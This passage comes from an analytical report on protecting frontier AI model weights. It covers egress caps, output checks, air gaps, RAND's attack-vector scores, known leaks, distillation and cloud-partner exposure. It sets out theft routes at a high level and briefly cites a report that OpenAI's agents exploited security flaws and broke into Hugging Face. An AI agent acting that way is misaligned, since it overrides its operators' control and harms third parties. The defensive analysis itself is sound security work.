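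The method also detects hidden data without blocking it, so a developer still has to decide whether to hold back suspicious answers, slow down the accounts involved or take the server offline. Holding answers until they pass the check would protect the weights best, but it would delay replies to customers.

Anthropic has built a similar system, according to its October update (Anthropic, 2026). The prototype runs on the company's live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began to digitally sign all the model text that moves through its internal systems. The signatures have already revealed one rare and harmless fault.

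Its stated purpose is different, however. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the company worried that sophisticated attackers might secretly modify a model after training, to sabotage its work or make the model serve their own aims. Anthropic has not said whether the prototype also looks for hidden weights, or how much of its traffic it checks. A system that compares answers with a trusted model could probably detect both tampering and hidden weights, but one that only confirms which weights produced an answer might miss data hidden in the choice of words.

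### Small secrets and isolated networks

An egress cap can't protect anything small, such as the key that decrypts a weight file, because any cap that lets the system work would also let the key through. RAND reports that side channels can leak a key, though many experts think they are too slow to leak a whole model. RAND's later report says the research ideas behind a model can also leak, through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

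The tightest egress limit is an air-gapped network. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they slowed its work, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the physical security that these environments would need.

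Isolation also needs regular testing. Many US networks for secret and top secret material automatically check whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year. An egress limit could fail in the same way if someone added a connection that bypassed it. To test for this, a developer should try to send harmless data out and confirm that the limit stops it.

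### Transfers that the developer has approved

An egress limit needs an exception for weights that the developer intends to send out. Under a cap of 70 gigabytes a year, copying a 1.4-terabyte model to another company's cloud would take 20 years. A thief who could trigger or imitate that exception would avoid the cap altogether, so the exception should cover only one file, one destination and a short period. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to weights would help prevent such misuse.

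The copy then needs protection at its new location. Anthropic's list of required controls for hosting partners includes audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. The partners may well use egress limits anyway, since large cloud companies monitor their networks closely, but a tight cap on Anthropic's own systems would not slow a theft from a partner's data centre.

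The developer also can't tell from its egress records whether an approved transfer was intercepted on the way. If someone tapped the cable, the records would show the expected file going to the expected address, just as they would for a safe transfer. A BGP hijack could deliver the data to the wrong machine without changing the recorded address. Once the weights have left the protected system, their safety depends on encryption and on the sender's check that it has reached the right server.

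## How does the network path compare with other ways to steal weights?

Most attackers would find it harder to steal weights by tapping a network or diverting its traffic than by tricking an employee, exploiting a software flaw or recruiting an insider. For the most capable state agencies, the network path is almost no harder, and experts expect them to be able to use all of these methods. The known leaks of weights seem to have come from people who already had access to a copy, and no public account of a theft from an AI company involves a false route or a wiretap.

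### Where network attacks fall in RAND's list

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the study that introduced RAND's security levels, lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems of some kind.

| Category | Number of vectors | Example |
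|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
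| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Walking into a server room under a false identity |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Nevo and colleagues' category "Eavesdropping and wiretaps" includes network interception. The category is broad, covering taps on office cables and the internet backbone as well as hidden microphones. They write that eavesdropping could capture the weights directly in transit, or could be one step in a longer operation by yielding a password, a key or material for blackmail. Neither of their two examples, laser microphones and a flaw in the video-call software Zoom, is a precedent for capturing a large file on its way between data centres.

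BGP hijacking has no entry of its own. A hijacker who copies passing traffic is eavesdropping, but the MyEtherWallet thieves of 2018 collected logins, which fits the credentials category better, and the Virtualizor attacker delivered a malicious update, which is a supply chain attack. The score for wiretaps therefore leaves out the kinds of hijack that have worked best.

### How feasible experts think each method is

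The study scores every vector for each of the five attacker classes. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
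| Newly discovered software flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Eavesdropping and wiretaps** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **5** |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The difference is largest at OC3, the class of crime syndicates and insiders, where an attacker has a better than 80% chance of success with social engineering but only 20–40% with a wiretap. At OC4 a wiretap scores the same as bribery, and at OC5 it matches or beats every other method in the table, so you can't predict from the scores which method a top intelligence agency would choose. Its choice would depend more on the access it already had and how much it minded being caught.

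An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, so capturing one useful password would be enough. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and a frontier developer should be harder to attack by any of these methods. A 5 for wiretaps therefore does not mean that a top agency has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model that way.

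Each score also describes a single operation. If five crime groups each had an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The scores are expert judgments from 2024, not measured success rates. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or written comments instead of numbers, so each score is a rough consensus rather than a true average. The experts disagreed widely about eavesdropping and the two upper classes of attacker, so a one-point difference means little, but the three-point difference between social engineering and wiretaps at OC3 is more likely to be meaningful.

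Some of the scores may already be out of date. Nevo and colleagues marked the vectors they thought could change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. They did not mark wiretaps, but the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 could make intercepted traffic more valuable, at least until companies change their key exchange.

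For a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts in 2025 how an attacker might steal the research ideas behind a model. The study did not rescore the theft of weights. Its list of 44 attack vectors still includes eavesdropping and has a separate entry for attacks on network components. The experts were most worried about human intelligence gathering, including from employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees.

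These results apply only partly to weights. A person can reveal a training technique in conversation, but not a terabyte of numbers. Interception is also more useful for stealing ideas, since a single overheard call may reveal one. The findings about credentials and misconfiguration apply more directly, because those mistakes can expose any kind of file.

### What thieves have taken from AI companies

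| Case | How it happened | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Someone posted a copy meant for approved researchers | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of a customer leaked a copy | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A hacker entered an internal messaging system | No |
| Google, 2022–23 | An engineer uploaded files to a personal account | None reported |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Criminals broke in, once through a cloud provider | None reported |

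Meta had been giving the LLaMA weights to approved researchers when a copy appeared online in March 2023. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies had chosen to share the weights with outsiders, so the leakers did not have to defeat the companies' security. Neither company was guarding those weights as closely as Anthropic now guards Claude's, which makes the leaks weak evidence about how someone would steal a closely held model.

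The intruder at OpenAI got much less. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that in early 2023 a hacker took details of the company's technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where it builds and stores its models. How the hacker got in is not public.

The Google case is the best documented because it went to trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The pages described Google's AI chips, the systems built from them and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but the department does not mention weights.

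In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

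The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding kept taking files for about a year from a company with a large security team. An egress limit would not have stopped him, because 2,000 pages are very little data, but it could slow someone trying to upload weights the same way.

Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs AI models for other companies, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a criminal group first took billing details and "secrets", the credentials that give people and programs access to a system. In the second break-in, criminals reached the company's research machines by attacking a cloud provider that hosted them. They got into datasets and "other AI-related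 data", a phrase too vague to show whether they took any customer's weights.

There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. During that time, however, companies found a way to copy some of the models' abilities without the weights. In this method, called distillation, a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

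Distillation requires only accounts with the developer. The resulting imitation may fall well short of the original, but it may be enough for a company that wants a competitive product. In 2024, RAND's experts gave distillation a score of only 2, even at OC4. Either that score now looks too low, or the firms that used distillation settled for less than a full copy.

### Why is there no known theft by hijack or wiretap?

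Attackers may choose easier ways to steal weights. Criminals who hijack routes have mostly gone after cryptocurrency, which brings in money immediately. A hijacker who wanted weights would have to intercept a brief transfer, and even then would probably get only ciphertext. By contrast, a stolen login may give direct access to a machine where the weights are already decrypted.

The attackers most able to tap a cable have little need to, compared with other attackers, because they also score 4 or 5 for bribery, social engineering and newly discovered software flaws. The known cases, which involved people with access, stolen credentials and a cloud provider, fit this explanation. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's own agents exploited security flaws before they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026.

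But the thefts most likely to use a wiretap are also the least likely to become public. Many of the national security experts who spoke to Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never come to light. The study concludes that counting detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and common advanced attacks are.

A passive tap leaves nothing in the developer's logs. A criminal usually has to reveal a theft eventually, by selling the data or demanding a ransom, but a government can use a stolen model in secret for years. Without Snowden's leak, the 2013 taps on Google's and Yahoo's links might still be secret.

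How easy an attack is also depends on the attacker. Nevo and colleagues point out that a state that has already built a capability can reuse it for far less than it cost to develop. An agency that already taps the right cable might find it cheaper and safer to add an AI developer to its targets than to recruit one of the developer's employees.

How much the missing cases should reassure a developer depends on how likely such a theft would be to come to light:

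odds of a theft after seeing no report = odds before × (1 − chance that a theft would have become public)

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of theft has happened. The lack of any public report should lower that estimate to about 2% if such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, but only to about 18% if it had a 10% chance. These figures are illustrative, but a widespread BGP hijack by criminals is probably closer to the 90% case and a state wiretap to the 10% case.

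The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals are not stealing weights with widespread hijacks, but poor evidence about government taps. However, states would hide any method they used. A government that has secretly stolen a model may well have bribed someone or exploited a software flaw, so this secrecy is a reason to worry more about states in general and only slightly more about the network path.

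### Are cloud partners a larger exposure?

A developer that runs its model in another company's data centres has to trust that company as well as the network. Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that by placing this trust in other companies, Anthropic violated its own security policy, in which it promised strong protection against several groups, including "corporate espionage teams". Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and was about to become available in Microsoft's, so he inferred that its weights were in a large number of ordinary data centres.

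He argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have virtually unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights and could extract them "without too much difficulty". He thought this was unlikely, and guessed there was roughly a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised protection it probably could not deliver.

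Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, which he took to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights, so it did not cover the threat Habryka described. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. This part of the dispute is about what Anthropic promised, and resolving it would not change how secure the weights are.

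Another commenter argued that having physical access to a server is very different from being able to read its data. AWS built its Nitro system so that no employee can view customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The TEE.fail attack on protected processors partly supports him, but it does not show that anyone could do the same to a Nitro machine in a working data centre without being noticed.

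People also disagree about motive. One critic, Max Hodak, wrote that such a theft would be a felony and that getting caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case of a large company taking that kind of risk anyway. Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve a theft unless AI became far more capable than it was then.

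None of them compared partner staff directly with outsiders on the network, and RAND's scores do not settle the question. Vendors with access to information score slightly lower than wiretaps at OC4 and OC5. Direct physical access scores higher than wiretaps at OC3 but lower at OC4 and OC5.

Partner staff are probably still the larger exposure. A partner's machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and they hold them for months, whereas an outsider on the network sees ciphertext for a few minutes. Partner companies do have more to lose, though, since they can be sued and their employees can go to prison. Those risks would not deter a foreign intelligence service tapping a cable. But such a service could also bribe or threaten a partner's employee, and criminals with no contacts at the partner can break into its systems, as they did to reach Fireworks.
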